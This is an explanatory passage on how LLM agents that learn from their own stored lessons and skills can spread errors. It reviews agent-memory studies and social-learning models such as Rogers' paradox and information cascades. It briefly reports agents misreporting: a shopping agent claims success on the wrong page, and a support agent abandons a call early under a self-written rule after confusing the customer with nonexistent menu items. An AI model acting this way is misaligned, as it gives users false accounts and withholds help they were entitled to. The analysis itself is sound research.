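In the last two experiments, the researchers supplied the false patterns. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, studied the mistakes agents make when they write lessons from their own attempts. (This is a different study from the one in which Zhao and other colleagues replaced stored rules with symbols.) The agents started with empty memories and learned only from failed attempts, without being told the outcome or the right answer. Three annotators then compared the lessons with the trajectories they came from and marked four kinds of error.

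| Share of reviewed lessons in which the agent... | Household tasks | Customer service | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credited a step that contributed to the failure | 21–44% | 28–38% | 20–43% |
| Blamed the wrong cause | 31–47% | 39–53% | 25–32% |
| Dropped a condition or overstated its certainty | 26–33% | 20–35% | 24–26% |
| Gave harmful instructions for future tasks | 24–37% | 27–43% | 23–39% |

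The ranges cover two backbones and up to three ways of storing lessons, and one lesson can contain several errors. The stronger backbone, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better than Qwen3.5-27B in 10 of the 12 comparisons with the same storage method, but in nearly every case each kind of error still appeared in at least a fifth of its lessons.

The researchers chose hard tasks that the same model had already failed three times, and an agent that doesn't know whether it succeeded is bound to misread some attempts. The shares would probably be lower in ordinary use, where agents succeed more often and tests report many of their failures.

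One household agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched all ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and used up its remaining steps looking for the lamp. In its lesson, the agent praised the search as systematic and advised future agents to finish one kind of container before starting another. The search had wasted most of the steps, but the agent credited the method because it had found the statue at the end.

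Another agent had to open a shop's "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves" page. It settled for "Racks, Shelves & Drawers", in a different department, and reported success. It then wrote a lesson saying to confirm the current page by checking the site's navigation labels. It had already done this and read the labels correctly. Its mistake was accepting a page with a similar name, which the lesson does not mention.

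The simplest case comes from the shopping tasks. Under the site's instructions, the agent had to go back from a results page before starting a new search. It forgot, got an error, went back and recovered. It explained the error correctly in its reflection, but in the lesson it stored for future agents, it left out the condition about starting a new search and wrote that they should always go back from a results page. An agent that followed this rule would never open a product. The gradient rule lost "early" and "tend to" in a similar way.

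Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, measured the harm lessons do when they omit the conditions under which they apply. They added one freshly written lesson at a time to an agent's memory and compared its scores with and without the lesson. Many lessons helped on tasks like the original and hurt on tasks that only looked similar. Broad, vaguely worded lessons did the most harm, including on tasks the agent could already solve. Some harmful lessons were valid rules with too wide a scope, and narrowing them reduced the harm while keeping the benefit.

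Correct lessons often didn't help much either. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had verified, agents got somewhat better at the tasks they had failed. But in four of the five combinations tested, they did no better on new tasks than agents with no lessons. The lessons were true but too specific to the steps of the original task.

Lessons from successful attempts helped much more on new tasks than lessons from failed ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because a failure shows only what went wrong, not what works. That is plausible, but task difficulty confounds their comparison. The successful attempts came from tasks that the model had solved in all three tries, and the failed ones from tasks that it had failed in all three, so the difference may arise because easier tasks produce clearer lessons.

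The most harmful lesson in the examples came from one failed phone-support case. The lesson was that agents should stop troubleshooting and transfer the customer to a human if the customer still could not find a setting after three different explanations. Nothing in the case supported the number three, and the agent had not tried all the possible repairs.

Two later attempts followed this rule. In one, the customer asked exactly which buttons to press. The agent was about to explain, but then recalled the rule and transferred the call with six of the required actions still undone. In the other, the agent confused the customer by asking them to find menu items that did not exist, such as "run_speed_test", and then treated their failure to find them as grounds for a transfer. Both attempts failed, but Zhao and colleagues did not rerun them without the rule, so the agent might have failed anyway.

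## Why does a wrong rule survive once it is in use?

An agent that trains only at the low learning rate and follows the rule "abort the run if the gradient spikes" loses three good runs in every 20. It can't see this loss in its own log if it records aborted runs as failures, which is natural because they produced no trained model.

| Runs at the low learning rate | Runs | Failures without the rule | Failures with the rule |
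|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 4 | 1 (25%) | 4 (100%) |
| No spike | 16 | 4 (25%) | 4 (25%) |

When the rule is in use, every run that spikes fails, and the correlation between spikes and failures is about 0.61, twice the 0.3 in the 40 runs that prompted the rule. An agent that checks the rule against the log of these runs will find more support for it than its author had, but all of that support comes from following the rule.

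The agent could mark these runs as aborted instead. That would remove the false evidence without adding any real evidence, because the log would contain no completed run with a spike. The phone-support rule about three explanations has the same defect, because once the agent transfers the call, nobody learns whether a fourth explanation would have worked.

Routine maintenance may not catch such a rule either. In their experiments on agent memory, Wang and colleagues included a version of AutoRefine, a system that regularly deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of its well-used skills. If an agent has had a skill in its context n times and succeeded k of those times, the skill's score is roughly

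(k / n) × log(1 + n).

The gradient rule was in use for 20 runs, 12 of which succeeded, so it scores 0.6 × log 21 ≈ 1.83. A skill that an agent used five times, succeeding each time, scores 1 × log 6 ≈ 1.79. The harmful rule ranks higher because agents used it more often. The score leaves out the 75% success rate without the rule, which would show that the rule does harm.

### The hot stove effect

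The same problem affects people and firms. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. In their model, a learner repeats what has worked and avoids what has not. The learner finds out when it has overrated an option, because it tries that option again, but not when it has underrated one, because it stops trying it. This biases the learner against risky options, whose early results vary a lot, and against new ones, which may go badly until the learner has had some practice. The bias can appear even if the learner has no dislike of risk or change.

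*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that trying an option less often is enough to cause the bias, even if the learner doesn't avoid it completely. In Denrell's example, an option's payoffs average zero in the long run. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative.

If the first two payoffs average +1, they add up to 2. The next ten should add nothing on balance, so the learner's final average will be about 2/12, or 0.17. If the first two average −1, the final average will be about −2/3, or −0.67. Good luck and bad luck were equally likely and equally large, but the final average keeps most of the error from bad luck and little of the error from good luck.

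For payoffs that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average error is

−σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)],

where k is the number of first tries, h the number of further tries after a good start and l the number after a bad one. With k = 2, h = 10, l = 1 and σ = 1, this gives −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with too low an estimate. A rule to abort sets l to zero, which makes the error −0.235.

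The learner in this example only takes an average. Denrell also considers a Bayesian learner, who starts with a reasonable prior and weights each observation properly. Such learners are right on average, but under his assumptions (normal distributions, and more tries after a better start) more than half still end up too pessimistic. A better model inside the agent would therefore not be enough to fix this, because the problem comes from which runs the agent sees.

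This suggests that false prohibitions should outlast false recommendations. Every agent that follows a rule to use a tool that usually breaks will see it break. A false recommendation goes uncorrected only when the tool works fairly well. Agents that succeed 70% of the time with the recommended tool have little reason to try another, even if it would succeed 90% of the time.

Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when the learner adapts more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory, but such a learner also sticks longer with options that really are bad. The gradient agent could deliberately accept a similar tradeoff by letting one in four of its spiking runs continue. At the low learning rate, that would be eight of every 160 runs, and about two of the eight would fail. If the true failure rate were the 65% in the original log, two or fewer failures would occur only about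 2.5% of the time, so the agent would have good reason to drop the rule. But if the rule were right, the agent would have run all eight to the end and lost about five of them.

### Agents copy what they retrieve

A mistake can also last because agents imitate the past attempts in their memory. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies three agents that store whole attempts and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for a new task. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and one identifies attacks on a network. Each agent started with 100 to 180 examples and then worked through between 1,200 and about 2,400 tasks. The researchers varied what each agent could add to its memory as it worked.

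| What the agent adds to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that are close enough to the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Xiong and colleagues measured how similar each task was to the task the agent retrieved from memory, and how similar the agent's output was to the retrieved output. As the memory filled up, the agents retrieved more similar tasks, and their outputs became more similar to the retrieved ones. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following.

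The correlation does not prove that the agents were copying. Similar tasks tend to have similar right answers, so a driver in a familiar situation should choose a familiar path even without an example to copy. The researchers also compared running averages, which can rise together just because the memory is growing.

A second test with the driving agent addresses this objection. The researchers compared the agent with a version that was given the same retrieved examples, but with the correct path in place of the one the agent had planned. Any difference in performance then had to come from errors in the examples. The agent using its own paths did worse from the start. When it stored every attempt, or every attempt that a language model had accepted, the gap grew during the run. When it stored only attempts close to the correct path, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent slightly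 outperformed the version with correct paths.

That last result is odd, since nothing should beat the correct path. It may mean that a correct record isn't always the most useful one to imitate. In the published version of the paper, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) add that some attempts that look correct make poor or even misleading examples.

Errors also did damage when the agent added nothing to its memory. After the researchers put random noise into the driving agent's starting examples, its performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks. The drop came only from copying the noisy examples. When the agent also stores its results, one bad example can lead to others.

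Even so, a large memory with many mistakes can be better than a small one. The health-records agent accepted an attempt whenever its own model rated the task as complete, and it added about 1,780 attempts. Only about 750 of its attempts in the whole run were correct, so more than half of what it added must have been wrong. It still answered almost twice as many questions correctly as the agent that kept only its 100 starting examples. The agent that stored every attempt did worse than both, and nearly nine out of ten of its additions were wrong.

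Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The main patterns also appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on the driving task. But all three models are far behind current ones, which may be better at spotting a bad example.

These memories contained records of attempts but no rules distilled from them. Zhao and colleagues found that agents respond much more to stored trajectories than to stored rules. If so, a wrong rule may do most of its lasting damage through the trajectories of the few agents that obeyed it.

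### From an old rule to a new one

Wang and colleagues describe how those trajectories can bring the error back as a new rule, a process they call error reproduction. With the gradient rule, it would happen as follows.

1. An agent retrieves the rule and aborts every run that spikes.
2. The system stores the trajectories, each of which shows a spike, an abort and no trained model.
3. Later, a language model reads a batch of these trajectories in order to write new rules. The old rule need not be in the batch.
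4. The model notices that no run with a spike ever produced anything useful. It writes, "An early gradient spike means the run will not yield a usable model."

In their notation, the chain is

s_parent → e_j → H → s_candidate,

where s_parent is the old rule, e_j is a trajectory that an agent produced with the rule in its context, H is the batch of records that the model reads, and s_candidate is the new rule.

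An agent that finds both the old rule and the new one will take them for two independent findings, because the new rule has its own wording and supporting trajectories. Deleting the old rule leaves the new one in the store, along with trajectories that a model could use to write a third. This chain of rules depends on agents obeying them at least some of the time, because an agent that ignores them lets its spiking runs finish and leaves accurate records.

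Wang and colleagues split the chance of this happening into three factors. Let q be the chance that the batch includes a trajectory produced with a bad rule in view. Let α be the chance that the model then writes a bad rule, and η the chance that the store accepts it. The chance that a round of rule-writing adds a bad rule with a bad ancestor is then

q × α × η.

If half of all batches include such a trajectory, 40% of those batches lead to a bad rule and the store accepts 90% of bad rules, then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 18% of batches add a bad rule to the store this way. These numbers are invented, and the formula doesn't show whether the old rule caused the new one. The result would still be 18% if the model also wrote bad rules 40% of the time from clean trajectories. Identifying the cause requires comparing rules that have bad ancestors with rules that don't.

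### An audit of descendants

Wang and colleagues made this comparison in six combinations of backbone and test environment. For every trajectory, they recorded which stored rules had been in the agent's context. They counted every rule a model later wrote from that trajectory as a descendant of those rules.

The researchers flagged a rule as bad if agents that had retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that had not. They measured success on held-out tasks, which the agents attempted with their memories frozen. Rules retrieved fewer than three times got no label.

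In most of the six settings, rules with at least one flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on simulated household tasks.

The gap is large, but Wang and colleagues say it shows an association, not a cause. Their main reason is that a flag doesn't measure harm. A memory system may retrieve certain rules mostly for difficult tasks, on which agents would fail anyway. A parent and its descendant are often about the same kind of task, so both would get flags even if both were good advice. Task difficulty is a confounder here, as the learning rate was in the earlier example.

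The researchers give several other reasons for caution. A rule drawn from many trajectories has more parents, so it is more likely to have a flagged one. The comparison group may include rules whose parents were never labeled, so its ancestry can't be assumed to be clean. Rules share ancestors and test tasks, so the observations are not independent. The record of parents shows only that a rule was in the agent's context, not that the agent acted on it. The results also don't include the number of rules in each group or a method for estimating uncertainty, and the researchers had not checked the totals against the detailed logs.

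The threshold of three retrievals adds a lot of noise. In the setting with the largest gap, agents with stored rules succeeded on about 43% of tasks. At that rate, a harmless rule that agents retrieved for just three tasks would be flagged about 60% of the time, because they would succeed on at most one of the three. If this noise were independent for each rule, it would tend to hide a real link between parents and descendants. But a parent and a descendant that agents retrieved for the same three tasks would have the same results, which would create a link where there was none.

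A direct test would start two copies of an agent with the same memory, plant a false rule in one, remove the rule after a few rounds, and count how often the same error appeared in each copy's later rules. This test wasn't possible in the audit. Error reproduction is a plausible mechanism, but nobody has a good estimate of how often it happens.

### When the whole collection gets worse

The model that writes new rules may also see the old ones directly. In Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, an agent works in rounds. In each round, it attempts a set of tasks with all its skills in context, and a model then distils new skills with the existing ones as reference. The collection grows according to

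M_r = M_{r−1} ∪ G(S_r).

Here M_r is the collection after round r, M_{r−1} is the collection after the previous round, and S_r is the set of new skills. The symbol ∪ means the two sets are combined. G is the check that new skills must pass, and in an ungated system it lets everything through. The model writes S_r with M_{r−1} in its context, so a flaw in an old skill can carry over into a new one.

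Shang and colleagues describe contamination at three levels, depending on where the harm shows up.

- **Individual:** adding one skill lowers the agent's success rate.
- **Combinatorial:** two skills are harmless separately but harmful together. For example, an agent could safely follow either "run every test after each edit" or "make one small edit at a time", but with both it might run out of time.
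- **Systemic:** the success rate rises as the collection grows, reaches a peak and then falls.

They looked for the systemic pattern on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks by typing commands into a terminal. With three hand-written skills and no learning, the agent solved 46% of the tasks. The table shows the results when it kept every skill the model distilled.

| Round | Skills in the collection | Tasks solved |
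|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% |

The agent's score improved until round three, then lost most of the gain. By the end, the agent had five times as many skills as in the first round, but its score was two points higher. When skills had to pass a test before being added, its score rose in every round and reached 72%.

These figures come from the 50 tasks that Shang and colleagues call the Event split, which also supplied the trajectories for the skills. As they acknowledge, the scores therefore overstate how well the agent would do on new tasks. This makes the decline more surprising, since the agent was getting worse at tasks from which it had drawn its own lessons.

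On 50 tasks, though, the fall from 62% to 50% is only six tasks. The agent made three attempts at each task, but the 95% confidence bands are still about 30 points wide, and those for the gated and ungated agents overlap in the middle rounds. Shang and colleagues rely instead on the shape of the two curves, and argue that 50 tasks could not produce such different trends by chance. That claim is too strong, because they report only one sequence of rounds for each method. Every round inherits the skills of the one before, so a single bad batch in round four could account for both of the low scores. They also report that the decline was worst on hard tasks, but there were only 17 of these, and the drop from 53% to 35% is about three tasks.

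If the decline is real, inherited errors are only one possible cause. By round five, the agent had 179 skills in its context, and that many could distract it even if every one were sound. Removing eight skills that the researchers had identified as harmful recovered only two points, which is consistent with both inherited errors and overcrowding. Adding sound but irrelevant skills to a small collection would help separate the two explanations.

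Shang and colleagues give one example in which an error may have passed from one skill to others. In round three, a model wrote a skill for resolving conflicts in git, a program that tracks changes to code. In round four, this skill led to two more, for merging and rebasing (two ways of combining changes). After the researchers removed the original skill, the agent still failed four of seven git tasks with the other two in its collection. An inherited error could produce these failures, but the agent might also have failed those tasks with no git skills at all.

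The same 179 skills did help on short tasks. On 200 tasks that each needed only one command, the agent solved 65.5% with the full ungated collection and 57.5% with the three hand-written skills. Shang and colleagues suggest that the agent uses few skills on such tasks, so errors have less chance to build up.

Wang and colleagues' longer experiment is also evidence against a general collapse. Their agents stored rules for ten rounds in nine combinations of backbone model and environment. At the end, agents that retrieved only stored rules had a higher average success rate than agents without a memory in all nine combinations, by 2 to 20 points. The result closest to the decline that Shang and colleagues found came from Llama-4-Scout with both rules and trajectories in its memory. Its scores fell in the later rounds, most of all on simulated science tasks. It finished at 7.2% on those tasks,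 compared with 9.4% for the agent without a memory, which is a difference of about one task out of the 60 held out.

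## When does a population gain from copying without testing?

An agent that copies a rule benefits from the trials behind it without running them. This helps the agent but adds nothing to what the group knows. If every agent copies, none will notice when the rule stops being true. Anthropologists, biologists and economists have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly with simple mathematical models of people and animals. The models need only a few numbers, such as how much effort a trial takes and how often the world changes, so the same arithmetic works for AI agents.

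### Rogers' paradox

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagined an animal called the snerdwump, which has to suit its behaviour to a changing environment. Some snerdwumps find out for themselves what works, and others copy. A slightly simplified version of his model has four assumptions:

- A tester always finds the right behaviour and pays a cost c.
- A copier pays nothing and does what a random member of the previous generation did.
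- Between generations, the environment changes with probability u, and a change makes all earlier behaviour wrong.
- Right behaviour is worth b, and wrong behaviour is worth nothing.

For AI agents, a generation might be one day's sessions, and a change might be a new version of a tool.

Let p be the share of testers and q the chance that a copier is right. A copier is right if the environment has not changed and the agent it copied was right. That agent was either a tester (probability p), who was certainly right, or another copier (probability 1 − p), who was right with probability q. So

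q = (1 − u)[p + (1 − p)q],

and solving for q gives

q = (1 − u)p / [1 − (1 − u)(1 − p)].

With b = 1, c = 0.2 and u = 0.1, the payoffs are as follows.

| Share of testers | Payoff of a tester | Payoff of a copier | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 44% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

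When copiers are rare, they earn more than testers, so their number grows. As it grows, more of them copy other copiers, and their information gets older. The growth stops when 44% of the population are testers, because copying no longer pays better than testing. By then, the average copier's information is 2.25 generations old (1/p), and the average payoff is 0.8, exactly what it would be if nobody could copy. Researchers call this Rogers' paradox. (Rogers drew his own graph for a much harsher world, with c = 0.9 and u = 0.8, and the mix happens to come out the same.)

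The paradox arises because a tester earns b − c whatever the others do. If agents can switch freely, testers and copiers must end up earning the same, so everyone earns b − c. Anything that makes copying more attractive brings in more copiers until the advantage is gone. If the environment changes only once in 100 generations, the share of testers falls to 4% and the average payoff is still 0.8. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) describe such imitation as free riding in *The cultural niche*, since imitators use information without producing any.

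Some generations also do much worse than the average. When the environment changes, every copier is wrong at once, and the average payoff for that generation drops to 0.36. *Model 18*, an online lesson that simulates Rogers' model, shows similar swings. The one simple exception it shows is an environment that never changes, where copiers take over almost completely and do better than testers.

Copying can still raise the average payoff in this model. The paradox is about the mix of testers and copiers that results when each agent does what is best for itself. In the table, a population held at 75% testers earns slightly more than 0.8, and the gain can be much larger when testing uses up much of the payoff and change is rare. With c = 0.5 and u = 0.01, about 1% of agents test if all are free to switch, and the average payoff is 0.5. Keeping the share of testers at 10% would raise the average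 to 0.87.

A company that runs all its own agents could do this by telling one in ten to test. Agents that belong to separate users, each trying to save money, are in much the same position as the snerdwumps.

### Copying first and checking afterwards

Rogers' learners either always test or always copy, but a real learner can do both. Boyd and Richerson replied in 1995 that copying raises the average payoff if it reduces the effort of testing or makes it more accurate, for example by letting learners test when testing is easy and copy when it is hard. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, studied a learner that copies first and explores for itself only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory.

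Suppose that every agent in the earlier example does this, and that checking a copied behaviour costs k. Everyone ends each generation with the right behaviour, either because the copy was right or because the agent noticed that it was wrong and explored. In the next generation, copies are therefore right unless the environment has changed. An agent has to explore with probability u = 0.1, which costs it 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 on average, so its payoff is

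1 − 0.02 − k = 0.98 − k.

This is more than 0.8 if k is below 0.18. In general, k must be below (1 − u)c, so the check must take somewhat less effort than finding the answer from scratch. In *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, Boyd and Richerson (1996) derive a broader condition for learners who may fail to find the answer and who can watch several others. With these numbers, their condition gives the same limit of 0.18, although k in their model is the penalty for being able to copy at all.

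Free riding can return if checking takes a lot of effort. An agent that skips the check in a population of checkers is right 90% of the time and earns 0.9. Checkers earn less than that once k is above 0.08, so some of them would do better to stop checking. A mixture of checkers and pure copiers then develops, with an average payoff of 1 − k/0.8. With k = 0.12, for example, the average is 0.85. The population still gains from copying until k reaches 0.16, when the average falls to 0.8. Enquist and colleagues' strategy always beats pure copying, but that result depends on how they count the effort of checking.

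Even a rather poor check is worth having if it takes little effort, because a mistake that gets through in one generation is checked again in the next. If a check catches only half of the wrong copies, about 91% of the population is right in the long run, and the average payoff is 0.89 − k. A check that takes no effort (k = 0) has to catch about 31% of wrong copies before the population does better than one in which everybody tests.

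All of this assumes that the agent can tell whether a copied behaviour worked. An agent can check with almost no effort whether a calendar's guest list is still called "attendees". The gradient rule is much harder to check, because the agent has to let several spiking runs finish, which is roughly the work that the rule's author should have done. For a rule like this, k is close to c, so there is little to gain.

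According to Enquist and colleagues, other kinds of learner can also displace this strategy when copying is very inaccurate, when the environment changes very often, or when copying takes much more effort than exploring.

### Skills that few could find alone

So far, every tester has found the answer. The case for copying is much stronger when most of them would fail. Suppose that a learner who explores finds a useful skill with probability d, and that everyone copies first and explores if the copy fails. If r is the share of the population that has the skill, then

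r = d + (1 − d)(1 − u)r, so r = d / [1 − (1 − u)(1 − d)].

If one learner in ten can find the skill alone and the environment changes once in 100 generations, r is about 92%, because copying spreads the skill to learners who did not find it themselves. If the environment changes once in ten generations, r is only 53%, because the population keeps losing the skill before it has spread.

In Boyd and Richerson's model, when the environment changes slowly, the benefit of copying is about nine times as large if everyone copies as it is if hardly anyone does, because the first copiers find few skilled individuals to learn from. The first agents to read a new shared store are in the same position, so an early trial could make sharing look less useful than it will become.

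Arctic exploration offers an example of inherited knowledge that individual intelligence can't replace. In 1846, Sir John Franklin's well-equipped British expedition became trapped in the ice at King William Island, and everyone on it eventually died. Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903–04, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and survived. Boyd and colleagues add that people often benefit from such knowledge without understanding it. In Fiji, pregnant women avoid certain fish, which reduces poisoning, but they give different explanations for the taboo.

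Copiers can even make progress without knowing what causes what. In another of their examples, a hunter notices that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. The uncle's bow is thicker, tapers less and has a different pattern of plaited sinew. The hunter copies all three features, although only the plaiting matters. Copying the other two does little harm, and if hunters keep copying the best bows, the better plaiting spreads.

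This spurious correlation does no harm because every hunt tests the bow, and people would soon stop copying a thicker bow that shot badly. The gradient rule isn't tested in this way. Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that people face a similar danger, because learners who trust common practice over their own judgement will also pick up harmful practices if the harm isn't obvious.

### A tournament that copiers won

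In *Why Copy Others?*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010) offered a €10,000 prize for the best strategy for learning in a changing world, and received 104 entries. The simulated agents had 100 possible behaviours, with different payoffs that changed over time. In each round, an agent could try a new behaviour, observe what another agent was doing, or use a behaviour it already knew and collect the payoff. The winning strategy learned almost entirely by observing others and gave less weight to older information.

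The tournament's design favoured copying without testing because it filtered out most bad behaviour before anyone could copy it. Agents generally used the best behaviour they knew, and an observer could see only behaviours in use. Suppose payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A behaviour found by a single random try is worth 50 on average, but an observer who copies an agent using the best of three such behaviours gets one worth 75 on average.

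An observer also got a rough estimate of a behaviour's payoff, and learned the true payoff as soon as it used the behaviour. It could then switch if the payoff was disappointing, so the winners did test what they copied by using it. Agents with poor payoffs left fewer descendants, which further reduced the amount of bad behaviour that others could observe.

A store of written rules has few of these filters. It may contain rules that no agent has used, like the skills that agents in *SkillsBench* wrote before their first attempt. A rule can stay in the store after every agent that tried it has abandoned it. The hot stove effect makes false prohibitions especially hard to filter out.

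The tournament also measured which strategies beat the others, not whether copying made the whole population better off. Rogers' copiers, too, beat the testers when there are few enough of them.

### When everyone tests and the group still gets it wrong

A population can also waste its tests without free riding. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) described how a group can go wrong even if all its members have their own evidence and reason correctly.

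Suppose agents decide one after another whether to adopt a rule, and half of all such rules are good. Each agent runs a small test that gives the right answer two times in three. Each agent can also see what earlier agents chose, but not their test results.

1. The first agent has only its own test, so it follows it.
2. If the second agent's test agrees with the first agent's choice, it makes the same choice. If not, the evidence is evenly balanced, and it flips a coin.
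3. If the first two agents made the same choice, the third agent copies them whatever its own test says. Their choices favour that option by odds of 2.5 to 1, and a single test can only shift the odds by a factor of 2.
4. The fourth agent knows that the third would have copied anyway, so the third choice tells it nothing new. It is in the same position as the third agent, and it copies too. So does everyone after it.
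5. If the first two agents made different choices, they cancel out, and the next agent starts again as if it were the first.

To see how often this ends badly, suppose that the rule is bad. The first agent adopts it with probability 1/3. The second then adopts it if its test is wrong (1/3), or if its test is right but the coin lands the wrong way (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3). The chance that both adopt the rule is therefore 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. The chance that both reject it is 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9, and in the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree and the process starts again. The share of sequences that settle on the wrong choice is

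(2/9) / (2/9 + 5/9) = 2/7 ≈ 29%.

The agents run their tests, but from the third agent on, the results no longer affect what anyone does. Economists call this an information cascade. The extra tests barely improve on the accuracy of an agent that ignored everyone else, which would be wrong 33% of the time. If 101 agents instead reported their test results and took a majority vote, they would be wrong less than once in a thousand times.

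The 29% figure depends partly on agents flipping a coin when their evidence is evenly balanced. If they followed their own test instead, the figure would be 20%, because the second agent's choice would always reveal its test result. A cascade is also easy to break. Even if 1,000 agents have adopted a rule, their choices provide no more evidence than the first two agents' choices did. An agent that ran two tests of its own and found that both went against the rule would be right to reject it.

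The number of agents that use a skill can be a poor guide to its quality. If most of them chose it because others had, a thousand users may be no better evidence that the skill is good than two users would be.

### A hundred separate mistakes or one shared mistake

Copying also changes how mistakes are distributed. If 100 agents each work out their own rule, with a 10% chance of getting it wrong, an average of 10 will have a wrong rule. If they all inherit one rule that has a 10% chance of being wrong, the average is the same, but either all 100 have a wrong rule or none do.

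| | Separate rules | One inherited rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents that are wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Typical spread around that average (standard deviation) | 3 | 30 |
| Chance that most agents are wrong | Practically zero | 10% |
| Chance that all agents are wrong | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 10% |

Both arrangements produce the same number of mistakes on average, so neither is better if each mistake does a fixed amount of harm. But mistakes that happen together often do more harm than the same number spread out. A company can work around ten failed agents, whereas 100 failures on the same day might shut it down.

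Shared mistakes are also harder to find. If 10 agents out of 100 have a bad rule, they do worse than the other 90, so comparing the agents can reveal the problem. A majority vote will also give the right answer. If all 100 have the same bad rule, there are no agents without it to compare them with, and they all vote for the same wrong answer.

Most real groups fall somewhere in between. Agents that run separate tests may still have the same backbone model or read the same misleading documentation. If each of n agents is wrong with probability e, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, the variance of the number of wrong agents is

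n e(1 − e)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With 100 agents, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 3 to almost 10. Those 100 agents average out errors about as well as nine independent ones would.

A shared rule takes far fewer tests to check well. If 100 agents each run one test that is wrong 10% of the time, each agent has a 10% risk of error. If they share one rule and test it five times independently, the majority result is wrong less than 1% of the time, and they run a twentieth as many tests. Sharing is a bad choice mainly when the agents put none of the effort they save into testing the shared rule.

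### Tests on artificial learners

Researchers have tested parts of this theory on simulated learners. The experiments below did not use language-model agents that exchange written rules, so they are better evidence about the mechanisms than about the size of any effect.

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, trained small neural networks by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from rewards. The tasks were to work out a hidden sequence of digits, visit goals on a grid in the right order, and find a short route through several cities. Each new generation could watch the previous one, but the chance of seeing it gradually fell to zero, so the new agents eventually had to act alone.

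On all three tasks, a series of generations did better than a single agent with the same total experience. Inheritance produced a real gain, but the learners had considerable help. On the grid task, the researchers picked the best performer of each generation for the next one to watch, a filter like the tournament's. Rewards also came quickly, so a bad copy was easy to detect. Part of the gain may have come from starting afresh, since a network that trains for a long time can get stuck in patterns it learned early. On the digit task, resetting part of a single network helped even without copying, although combining resets with copying worked best.

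In one version of the experiment, agents first learned how to learn from others by watching an expert that made deliberate mistakes. On the digit task, Cook and colleagues found that later generations improved less if this expert had been too accurate. They think the agents came to rely on it and explored too little. If the expert was too unreliable, the agents never learned how to learn from others.

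*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) also reports over-reliance. Simulated learners searched a grid for rewards, first alongside an expert for ten episodes and then alone for ten more. While the expert was there, all the learners that used it did better than the lone learners. After it left, those that had tended to follow its movements without building a map of the grid did worse than comparable learners that had been alone from the start. Learners that followed the expert but also built a map kept improving. When the researchers swapped two of the rewards, the learners with maps recovered.

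In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) simulated 1,000 people who could either learn for themselves, with some penalty and a fair chance of failure, or consult an AI system without penalty. At every step, the AI system took on the population's average knowledge. The population's collective understanding score settled at 0.58, the same as without the AI system. The result did not change when copying the AI system carried a lower penalty or was more accurate relative to copying another person.

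They then tried two safeguards. In one, people could not consult the AI system when it was likely to be less reliable than learning for themselves. This greatly reduced their use of the system but did not change the population's score. In the other, people checked whether the AI system's answer worked and learned for themselves if it did not. This raised the score, though by less when the world changed very quickly.

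Collins and colleagues also let the AI system learn from the world directly. When this learning took few resources, the system helped a great deal if it usually learned successfully, but if it was often wrong, the population's understanding suffered unless people checked what they were told. In a further simulation, each use of the AI system cut a person's own chance of learning successfully by a tenth. After seven uses, that chance had fallen by more than half, and the population ended up worse off than in the same simulation without this loss of skill. People who could also learn from one another, though this took more resources, gradually stopped relying on the AI system and avoided most of the damage.

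*When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) extends the simulation to several AI systems and reports that the paradox disappears when a coordinator directs each learner to a suitable source. This resembles copying the most successful hunter's bow. It works if the coordinator knows which source suits each learner, and finding that out requires some testing.

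## How do errors spread among AI agents that share what they write?

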